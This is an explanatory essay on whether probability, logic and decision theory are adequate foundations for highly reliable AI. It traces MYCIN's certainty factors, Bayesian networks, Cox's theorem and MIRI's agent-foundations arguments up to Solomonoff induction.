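# Whether probability theory and formal logic are adequate foundations for highly reliable AI

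## What probability, logic and decision theory offer, and what they assume

Probability theory, formal logic and decision theory are the standard mathematical accounts of good reasoning. Probability theory covers how strongly to believe a claim when the evidence is incomplete. Formal logic covers which conclusions follow from given premises, and decision theory covers how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Researchers in artificial intelligence have drawn on all three since the field began.

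Whether these tools are adequate foundations for *highly reliable* AI is a separate question. A highly reliable system reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its designers did not foresee. In the mid-2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, argued that important parts of the theory are missing. Critics answered that the existing tools, or engineering without much theory, would be enough. The question is still open. Levine thinks safe AI requires new mathematics and, in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), invited mathematicians to help build it.

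Much depends on what "adequate foundation" means. A body of theory can serve as:

- a language able to state the problem;
- a definition of the ideal solution;
- a source of guarantees about a system that somebody has actually built.

Chess shows how far apart a solution in principle and a solution in practice can be. The rules and a definition of checkmate are enough to state the problem. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out every legal continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the finished games to find the best move. No computer can build that tree, so Shannon had solved chess only in principle. Solving it in practice, with a program that beats the best humans in the time available, took many more ideas and another 47 years, until IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. A guarantee about Deep Blue, such as that it would never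 overlook a forced mate in five, would have been a separate achievement.

In MIRI's technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the chess example to point out that working out how to play chess in principle was itself hard. They cite Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess move does not. Poe lacked the idea of a tree of possible moves, which better machinery would not have given him.

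### Probability

A probability, in the sense that matters most here, is a number measuring how confident a reasoner is in a statement. Such numbers obey three axioms:

1. $P(A) \ge 0$ for every statement $A$.
2. $P(A) = 1$ if $A$ is a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
3. $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true.

The modern mathematical theory, which adds a version of the third axiom for infinite sequences of statements, dates from Andrey Kolmogorov's work of 1933. To bring in evidence one needs *conditional* probability, the probability of $A$ given $B$, which is the ratio $P(A \mid B) = P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. Writing out this ratio in both directions and combining the two gives Bayes' rule, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

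$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose 1% of a factory's components are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 components, the test flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that a component is faulty from 1% to 90/585, or about 15%, so most flagged components are still sound. Bayesians treat this move from $P(H)$ to $P(H \mid E)$ as the general rule for learning.

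The rule also captures familiar patterns of scientific reasoning. If a theory $A$ implies a prediction $B$, and neither was certain or ruled out beforehand, then $P(A \mid B) = P(A)/P(B)$, which is larger than $P(A)$, so a successful prediction makes the theory more plausible. Swanson (2024) cites this result in *The Principles of Probability* and concludes that no tool is better than modern probability for quantified reasoning under uncertainty.

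The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey these axioms is the *Dutch book argument*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It treats a degree of belief as a price, so someone who is 60% sure of rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. If this person is also 50% sure that it will *not* rain, they should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker can then sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses ten cents whether or not it rains.

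A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts it. If someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, a Dutch book can always be made against them. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book is possible if the prices obey the axioms, given suitable restrictions on which bets count.

The argument has weak points, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* goes through a long list of them. A person can simply refuse to bet. The bookmaker could also take the other side of every bet, which would hand the incoherent bettor a sure *gain*; the philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the "Czech Book" argument. Ramsey and de Finetti themselves saw incoherent beliefs as a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading it matters less whether anybody ever turns up to collect the money. (There is also a defence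 that leaves betting out altogether, Cox's theorem.)

### Formal logic

Deductive logic deals only with certainties. A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A computer can check every step. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

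The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms for "the next number", addition and multiplication. It also has a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does. Numbers can encode other things, such as programs and proofs. For a program that computes a yes or a no, there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the answer is yes. Researchers can therefore use PA as a simple model of a reasoner that proves things about machines, including machines that are themselves reasoners.

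In the early 1930s, Kurt Gödel found limits to what formal systems can prove. His first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

- Give every formula and every proof a code number. "Number $x$ encodes a proof of formula $y$" is then a statement of arithmetic.
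- Build a sentence $G$ for which the system proves: $G$ holds if and only if no number encodes a proof of $G$.
- If the system proved $G$, it could also verify that this proof exists, and so it would prove "not $G$" as well. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove $G$.
- But then $G$ is true, since it is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists. So a sound system doesn't prove "not $G$" either.

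The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside the system. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then $G$". A consistent system of this kind can't prove $G$, so it can't prove its own consistency either. Löb's theorem of 1955 extends the limit to individual statements, showing that the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only when it can prove $P$ itself.

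Alfred Tarski's theorem concerns truth instead of proof. Suppose the language of arithmetic contained a formula $\text{True}(x)$ such that $\text{True}(\ulcorner A \urcorner)$ held exactly when $A$ did, where $\ulcorner A \urcorner$ is the code number of $A$. One could then build a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, an arithmetical version of the liar paradox, and derive a contradiction. So a consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own language. A richer language can define truth for the original one, but not for itself.

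Gödel's theorem is about provability in a particular system. A statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another, if only by adding it as an axiom. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore corrects the common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths nobody can ever prove. The incompleteness theorems also do not apply to some useful theories. Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete, and that an algorithm can decide every statement in it.

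### Expected utility

Decision theory adds values to beliefs. Its central quantity is the *expected utility* of an act, the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if one performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's *utility*, a number for how much one values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since its outcome is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker should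 take the umbrella.

If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the recommendation changes to leaving it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, and it isn't obvious what those sizes could measure.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used lotteries to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

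This works if the person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- *Continuity*: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both $A$ and $B$, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

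Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and units. The theorem concerns only how a person's preferences relate to one another and places no restriction on what the person wants.

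Each axiom has defenders and critics. One argument for transitivity is much like the Dutch book argument. Someone who will swap $A$ for $B$, then $B$ for $C$, and then pay to swap $C$ for $A$ ends up with $A$ again and less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

Independence is harder to defend. In a version of Maurice Allais's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, and independence requires that removing a shared chance leave the preference unchanged. Whether these people are making a mistake is still disputed.

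Unlike lotteries, most real choices don't come with known odds. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that covers such choices. Savage started from preferences among *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. Combined with Bayes' rule, this gives the standard picture of an ideal agent, which holds probabilities over the states of the world, updates them on evidence, and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

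### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

All of these results are conditional. If a bettor's prices obey the axioms, no bookmaker can guarantee them a loss. If the same gamble is repeated independently many times, the law of large numbers implies that average winnings will very probably be close to the expected value. Applying such a theorem to a real machine requires checking that the machine and its environment meet the theorem's conditions. Four conditions matter especially for AI.

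*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Under this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

The axioms of probability assume that a reasoner recognizes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(B)$ must be at least as large as $P(A)$, however long the shortest proof of the implication is. So a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of PA must be certain of every theorem of PA. One can weaken axiom 2 to cover only the simplest tautologies, but then a reasoner may obey all the axioms and still face a sure loss from betting against some other logical truth. No computer can fully comply with the original axioms, because Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic (the usual logic of "all" and "some"),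 whether it is a logical truth.

Soares and Fallenstein use a black box with one input chute and two output chutes to illustrate the problem. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a chain of levers, ramps and pulleys that carries a ball from the input chute to one of the output chutes. Ordinary uncertainty is not knowing *which* machine is in the box. Suppose it is machine X with probability 0.7 and machine Y with probability 0.3, where X sends the ball to the top chute and Y to the bottom one. Then the probability that the ball comes out of the top chute is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. The 0.7 and 0.3 on the left represent all the uncertainty. The theory assumes we already know what each machine does, which is where the 1 and 0 come from.

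If someone opens the box and finds machine X, with a complete blueprint, no ordinary uncertainty remains, and under probability theory they must assign probability 1 to the top chute. But they may still have no idea where the ball will come out, because tracing several hundred levers takes time. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about something that a person's information already settles but that they haven't worked out. They can reduce it by thinking more, but not by further observing the machine's parts.

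A confidence of 0.5 in the meantime is a mistake by the betting standard, even though it seems sensible. It means being willing to sell a ticket for 50 cents when the blueprint guarantees that the ticket will pay a dollar. Levine states the general problem as how an agent should assign "something like probabilities" to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The box is an example because one can write a sentence of PA that is true exactly when the ball comes out at the top.

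*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Suppose a learner considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, and begins with equal confidence in each. The real coin sits in a device that makes it alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. After the first head, the learner uses Bayes' rule to assign 90% probability to the heads-biased coin, so it expects another head with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. It gets a tail, which returns it to equal confidence, and the cycle repeats forever. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly each time but never learns the pattern, because alternation is not among its hypotheses and conditioning cannot add it.

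*A clean boundary between agent and environment* means that the two affect each other only through defined channels, the agent's observations and actions. A program that forecasts the temperature of a data centre violates this assumption if it runs in the same building, because its calculations heat the air. Soares and Fallenstein describe a real case in which the boundary was in the wrong place. Bird and Layzell (2002) used a search algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant could not have produced that solution.

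*A given list of actions with defined consequences* is the decision table, which has a row for each act, a column for each state, and an outcome in every cell. In the umbrella example, somebody has filled in the table before the theory is applied. Savage's theorem requires the table to include, for every outcome, an act that produces that outcome in every state. Critics have asked what act could bring everyone total bliss even in the state where a meteor wipes out humanity.

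A different difficulty arises when the decision-maker is a deterministic computer program. Suppose the program will output "left". The table still needs an entry for what would happen if it output "right", but the program's code and input rule that out. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to define a situation in which a fixed algorithm gives an output other than the one it actually gives.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power, which Shannon allowed for in chess, could meet some of these conditions. It could trace the blueprint at once, so it would no longer be uncertain about the ball. It could also expand its hypotheses to include every world that a computer program could generate, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which would restore realizability for any such world. Unlimited computing power is enough for chess because the rules give the legal moves and the result of each, and thinking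 about the position doesn't change it. In other problems, more computing power does not by itself determine where a program ends and the machine it runs on begins, or what would result from an act the program will never perform. A reasoner that is part of the world also cannot have unlimited power to simulate that world, since it would have to simulate its own computations too.

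## Rules of thumb against probability in expert systems (1970s–1990s)

In the 1970s AI researchers began to build *expert systems*, programs that give advice in a narrow field using knowledge collected from human specialists, usually as if–then rules. Much of that knowledge is uncertain. A doctor may know only that a laboratory result *suggests* a certain bacterium. Probability theory was the obvious tool for this, but many designers devised ad hoc substitutes, methods that work in practice without a theory to explain when and why. Other researchers later tested and analysed these methods closely, so they are a good historical test of whether such substitutes are enough.

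The main objection to probability was practical. A complete description of $n$ yes-or-no variables takes $2^n - 1$ probabilities, or more than a billion for 30 symptoms. Nobody had the records to estimate that many probabilities, and no computer of the time could have summed over them.

A common shortcut, which its critics called "idiot Bayes", assumed that each patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms were *conditionally independent* given the disease, meaning that once the disease is known, one symptom gives no information about the others. The designer then needs only one number for each pair of disease and symptom, plus one for how common each disease is. But symptoms are often correlated among patients with the same disease. Adams (1976) also complained in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that even with the independence assumption, most realistic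 applications needed an unmanageable number of estimates.

Researchers developed several alternatives:

- *Default logic*, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, allows conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them. A program concludes that a bird can fly, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin.
- *Fuzzy logic*, due to Lotfi Zadeh, gives statements degrees of truth. A drug dose might be "adequate" to degree 0.7.
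- *Dempster–Shafer theory* measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and can leave some support uncommitted. A report from a witness who is 70% reliable gives a burglary 0.7 support, but the other 0.3 doesn't count as support for there having been no burglary.

Methods for reasoning under uncertainty don't all address the same problem. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, from the mid-1980s, distinguishes the vagueness of language, which fuzzy logic deals with, from degrees of belief, which probability deals with. For example, a doctor can know the exact dose and still hesitate to call it "adequate" because the word is vague.

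### MYCIN's certainty factors

The best-known substitute for probability came from MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues developed at Stanford to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It eventually had about 500 rules. Nearly every rule carried a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1, a specialist's estimate of how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. A factor of 1 meant proof, −1 meant disproof, and 0 meant the evidence had no bearing.

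MYCIN combined these factors with simple arithmetic:

- If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $a$ and $b$, the combined factor is $a + b(1-a)$.
- If the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for the next, the factors are multiplied together.
- If a rule has several conditions, the weakest one counts.

The first formula moves belief part of the remaining distance towards certainty, and the order in which the rules are applied doesn't affect the result. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the first rule leaves a gap of 0.5 and the second closes 90% of that gap, which gives 0.95.

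The formula gives too high a factor when it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a laboratory finding supports a diagnosis with factor 0.6, and it reaches the program twice, once in the laboratory's report and once in a doctor's note that copies the report. The combined factor is $0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.84$, and a third copy would raise it to 0.936, although the copies add no new evidence. In *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992), David Heckerman, who worked on a later medical system at Stanford, illustrates the same failure with the Chernobyl disaster. In his example, radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths on the basis of one telephone interview. He points out that MYCIN's formula gives the same answer as it would for three independent investigations.

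The developers also found in use that a single contrary rule could cancel many favourable ones, which occasionally led to wrong inferences. At first MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the first total to 0.999, and then one contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored conclusions at or below 0.2, so it would ignore this one. From about 1977 the developers divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, which in this case gives $0.199/0.2$, or more than 0.99.

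Even so, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, chosen by a physician who didn't know how the program worked. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, and the treatment the patients had actually received was included as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

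| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Five specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN's 65% was also higher than the best individual specialist's score of 62.5%. In every case it prescribed a treatment effective against the organism responsible, while two of the five specialists failed to do so at least once. With only ten cases, a lead of two ratings out of 80 over the best specialist means little, but the result is strong evidence that MYCIN performed at about the level of the specialists.

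In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much of this was due to certainty factors by rerunning the ten cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, gives the results. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN's list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in three.

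The exact certainty factors hardly mattered because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, a single rule often settled a question, and one drug can work against many organisms. MYCIN's success probably came mostly from the medical knowledge in its rules. Its developers doubted that certainty factors would have been good enough if MYCIN had needed to name the single most likely diagnosis. In January 1976 Shortliffe outlined several alternative models and favoured one that also used prior probabilities. Nobody built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already doing so well.

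Some on the team also worried about changing the system later. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance. The evaluation couldn't show this, since it tested only the existing rules.

### The assumptions inside the formula

Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability. Adams showed that much of the scheme could be *derived* from probability plus independence. Let $a$ measure how strongly evidence $e_1$ supports a disease $h$, defined by

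$$\frac{P(e_1 \mid \text{not } h)}{P(e_1)} = 1 - a,$$

and define $b$ in the same way for $e_2$. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both in the whole population and among people without the disease, the ratio for both together is $(1-a)(1-b)$. The combined support is one minus this, which is $a + b - ab$, MYCIN's formula.

Specialists who supplied the factors one rule at a time could not see what this assumption required. Suppose one person in eleven has the disease, and the first piece of evidence has a factor of 0.7. By Adams's definitions, that evidence is eight times as common among people with the disease as in the whole population. If the second piece is independent of the first both in the whole population and among people with the disease, its factor can be at most about 0.04, although MYCIN would have accepted any value. A larger factor would push the probability of the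 disease above 1.

Adams also found that certainty factors can rank diagnoses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, it closes half the gap to certainty, so the certainty factor is 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of another disease from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor is 0.75, although the second disease is still less likely. Adams thought MYCIN had avoided these problems because its hypotheses were simple and its chains of reasoning were short, and he expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

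Ten years later, Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) found that, under the original definition of certainty factors, the result depended on the order of the evidence. For example, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, applying the favourable evidence first gives a final probability of 0.41, while applying it second gives 0.76.

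Heckerman repaired the certainty factor by defining it in terms of the *likelihood ratio* $\lambda$, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, the factor is $(\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence, and this gives MYCIN's formula exactly, including the 1977 correction for conflicting evidence. For example, a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. Two independent findings of that strength have a combined ratio of 6.25, which corresponds to a factor of 0.84. If the second finding only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 2.5 and the factor should stay at 0.6.

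This requires the evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, whereas idiot Bayes requires independence only within each disease. With three or more competing diseases, "not disease A" is a mixture of the others, and symptoms that are independent within each disease will usually be correlated in the mixture. So the designers, who had adopted certainty factors to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of idiot Bayes, ended up making stronger ones.

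### The Pathfinder comparison

At workshops in the 1980s, some researchers argued that the choice of inference method made little difference in large systems. Heckerman's work on Pathfinder, a system that helped pathologists choose among 51 diseases of the lymph nodes, gave him reason to doubt this. The team began with a method loosely based on Dempster–Shafer theory, then switched to idiot Bayes (which Heckerman calls "simple Bayes") without telling the pathologist who was testing the program. After a few cases, the pathologist asked what they had done to it and called the result fantastic.

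Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988) then formally compared a close relative of MYCIN's formula, the team's earlier Dempster–Shafer method, and simple Bayes. All three used the same probabilities from one pathologist, so only the arithmetic differed. In 24 cases, the pathologist rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each method's output matched the pathologist's own beliefs. Simple Bayes averaged 8.52, the relative of MYCIN's formula 7.33, and the Dempster–Shafer method 0.03.

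A second measure used decision theory to assess how serious the errors were. The pathologist judged, for example, what risk of immediate, painless death would be worth accepting to avoid having Hodgkin's disease and being told it was a viral infection. Heckerman expressed the answers in *micromorts*, one-in-a-million chances of death. On average, simple Bayes and the relative of MYCIN's formula each left the patient 831 micromorts worse off than the best diagnosis possible from the same observations. The Dempster–Shafer method left the patient 10,587 micromorts worse off, equivalent to about a one-in-a-hundred chance of death.

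Probability clearly beat the Dempster–Shafer method, but it beat the relative of MYCIN's formula only on the pathologist's ratings, and the statistical evidence for that difference was modest. The Dempster–Shafer method used was also crude, and Heckerman described it as the work of novices. It could not count evidence *against* a disease, so it is a poor test of Dempster–Shafer theory in general.

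Simple Bayes also had failures. In 5 of the 24 cases, the pathologist preferred the output of the MYCIN-like method. Heckerman explains that both methods counted correlated symptoms more than once, but the MYCIN-like method's extra independence assumption flattened its output and partly cancelled the error. He also dropped two further cases, in which the pathologist had found the observations confusing and both methods had given all 51 diseases a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. According to Heckerman's book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, the pathologist reassessed every probability for a later version and paid close attention to unlikely events.

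### Cox's theorem and its critics

Some researchers defended probability on principle as well. Peter Cheeseman argued in 1985 that it was sufficient for all reasoning under uncertainty, and that its critics erred by treating probabilities as frequencies instead of degrees of belief. He relied mainly on Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946.

Cox assumed that a degree of belief is a single real number, and that beliefs fit together in two ways:

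1. The belief in "not $A$" depends only on the belief in $A$.
2. The belief in "$A$ and $B$" depends only on the belief in $A$ and the belief in $B$ given $A$. Call the function that combines them $F$.

We can then work out the belief in "$A$ and $B$ and $C$" by combining $A$ and $B$ first, or $B$ and $C$ first. Both orders must give the same answer, so $F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$. If $F$ is also smooth enough, the only solutions are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. With further work, Cox concluded that any such system of beliefs is probability theory, perhaps on a different scale.

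This argument has a gap, and *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) showed that it matters. The argument proves the equation only for values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that occur as actual beliefs. With finitely many possibilities there are only finitely many such values, and $F$ can violate the equation at others. Halpern built an example with 12 possible states, whose beliefs are ordinary probabilities except for a tiny shift $\delta$ in some of them. It meets both of Cox's conditions with a smooth $F$. If the equation held everywhere, two of the beliefs would have to be equal, but they are $3/19$ and $(3-\delta)/19$. No change of scale turns these beliefs into probabilities.

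The theorem can be repaired by adding assumptions. Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994, but it requires so many events that the beliefs come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, which takes infinitely many possibilities. Other versions assume the equation for $F$ outright (as Cox had done, along with a less natural equation for negation), or extend a finite problem with endless imaginary coin tosses that are irrelevant to it. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern considers all of these assumptions strong and arguably unnatural. As late as 2015, in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper knew of no single proof that covered both a roll of two dice and the infinite spaces used in modern statistics.

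This weakens the claim that every sensible alternative to probability must be equivalent to it, but it doesn't show that using probability is a mistake. The claim was also limited from the start because it requires each belief to be a single number. That requirement excludes imprecise probability, a viable alternative that uses ranges or sets of probabilities.

Another objection is that probability, though popularly described as an extension of logic, neatly extends only *propositional* logic. Cox's theorem covers this logic, which joins statements with "and", "or" and "not". Mathematics and much ordinary knowledge need *predicate* logic, which adds "all", "some" and relations between things, as in "every infected patient caught the disease from somebody". Haim Gaifman assigned probabilities to such sentences in 1964, but their meaning still comes from predicate logic, and keeping the probabilities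 coherent requires logical omniscience, which Church's theorem rules out for any computer.

### Bayesian networks

The practical objection that probability needed too many numbers became much weaker in the 1980s. Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed *Bayesian networks* (also called belief networks) and methods of calculating with them, which he described in an influential 1988 book. Several others had invented the idea earlier, starting with the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921.

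A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables directly influence which. In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes's neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, both telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Either a burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm, and the radio would probably report an earthquake. The arrows run from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each telephone call, and from the earthquake to the radio report.

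Each variable needs one probability for each combination of states of its direct causes. The alarm has two causes and needs four numbers, each call and the radio report need two, and burglary and earthquake need one each. That makes 12 numbers, compared with 63 for a full description of six yes-or-no variables. The total is smaller because the network omits arrows between variables that don't directly affect each other, such as burglary and Watson's call, since Watson reacts only to the alarm.

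With Heckerman's numbers, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.16%. If Holmes then hears of an earthquake on the radio, the probability that the alarm really rang rises from about 17% to 73%, but the probability of a burglary falls to about 0.06% because the earthquake explains the alarm.

A system of separate rules cannot easily reproduce this. Given the rules "if earthquake, then alarm" and "if alarm, then burglary", MYCIN's arithmetic would make the radio report count as evidence *for* a burglary. Adding a rule that an earthquake makes burglary less likely would not fix this, because without the telephone calls the earthquake should not change the probability of a burglary. In the network, both results follow from the same 12 numbers. Giving the shared interview its own node also solves the Chernobyl problem.

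Networks also suited the experts, because doctors generally find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease, which is the judgment MYCIN had required. Shortliffe, MYCIN's co-creator, came to agree that networks were the better approach. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that networks overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors.

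Exact calculation in these networks can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A network can also have a missing arrow or a badly chosen probability. But its diagram shows the independence assumptions, so a specialist can object to them, whereas in MYCIN they were implicit in a formula.

MYCIN is good evidence that a substitute for probability can perform at expert level in the field it was built for, but weaker evidence about what happens when the right theory doesn't exist yet. Adams and Heckerman could work out where certainty factors fail because they had Bayes' rule to compare them with. The developers had run their own trials on several hundred cases and found little reason to replace the formula.

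## The argument that parts of the theory are missing (2013–2015)

In the mid-2010s, researchers at MIRI argued that part of the theory needed to design advanced AI did not exist yet, so designers would have no equivalent of Bayes' rule to check their ad hoc methods against. The researchers looked for the gaps by starting with the most powerful result the classical tools had produced, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an environment it knows nothing about.

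### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of bits. The predictor's hypotheses are all the programs that could be printing the sequence. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains the method, now known as *Solomonoff induction*, roughly as follows:

1. Give each program a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits.
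2. After each observed bit, discard every program that printed something else.
3. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next.

The weights favour simple explanations. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. One surviving program is 10 bits long and alternates forever, while another is 20 bits long, alternates a thousand times and then prints only zeros. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. Unlike the learner in the earlier coin example, Solomonoff's predictor has alternation among its hypotheses from the start, along with every other pattern a program can produce.

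Let $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the method gives to the bit $x_t$ that actually comes next. If the shortest program for the whole sequence is $K$ bits long, then, as Hutter (2003) shows in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K$$

This holds because the shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the mixture, so the predictor never gives the true sequence a probability below $2^{-K}$. Every bad prediction lowers that probability, so the predictor can make only a limited number of them. If $K$ is 1,000, the sum is at most 347. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below 1/2, it adds more than 1/4 to the sum, so this happens fewer than 1,400 times in an infinite sequence. When the source is random and a program can compute its probabilities, the predictions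 converge to those probabilities. Hutter concludes that, leaving aside the computation required, the problem of sequence prediction has been solved.

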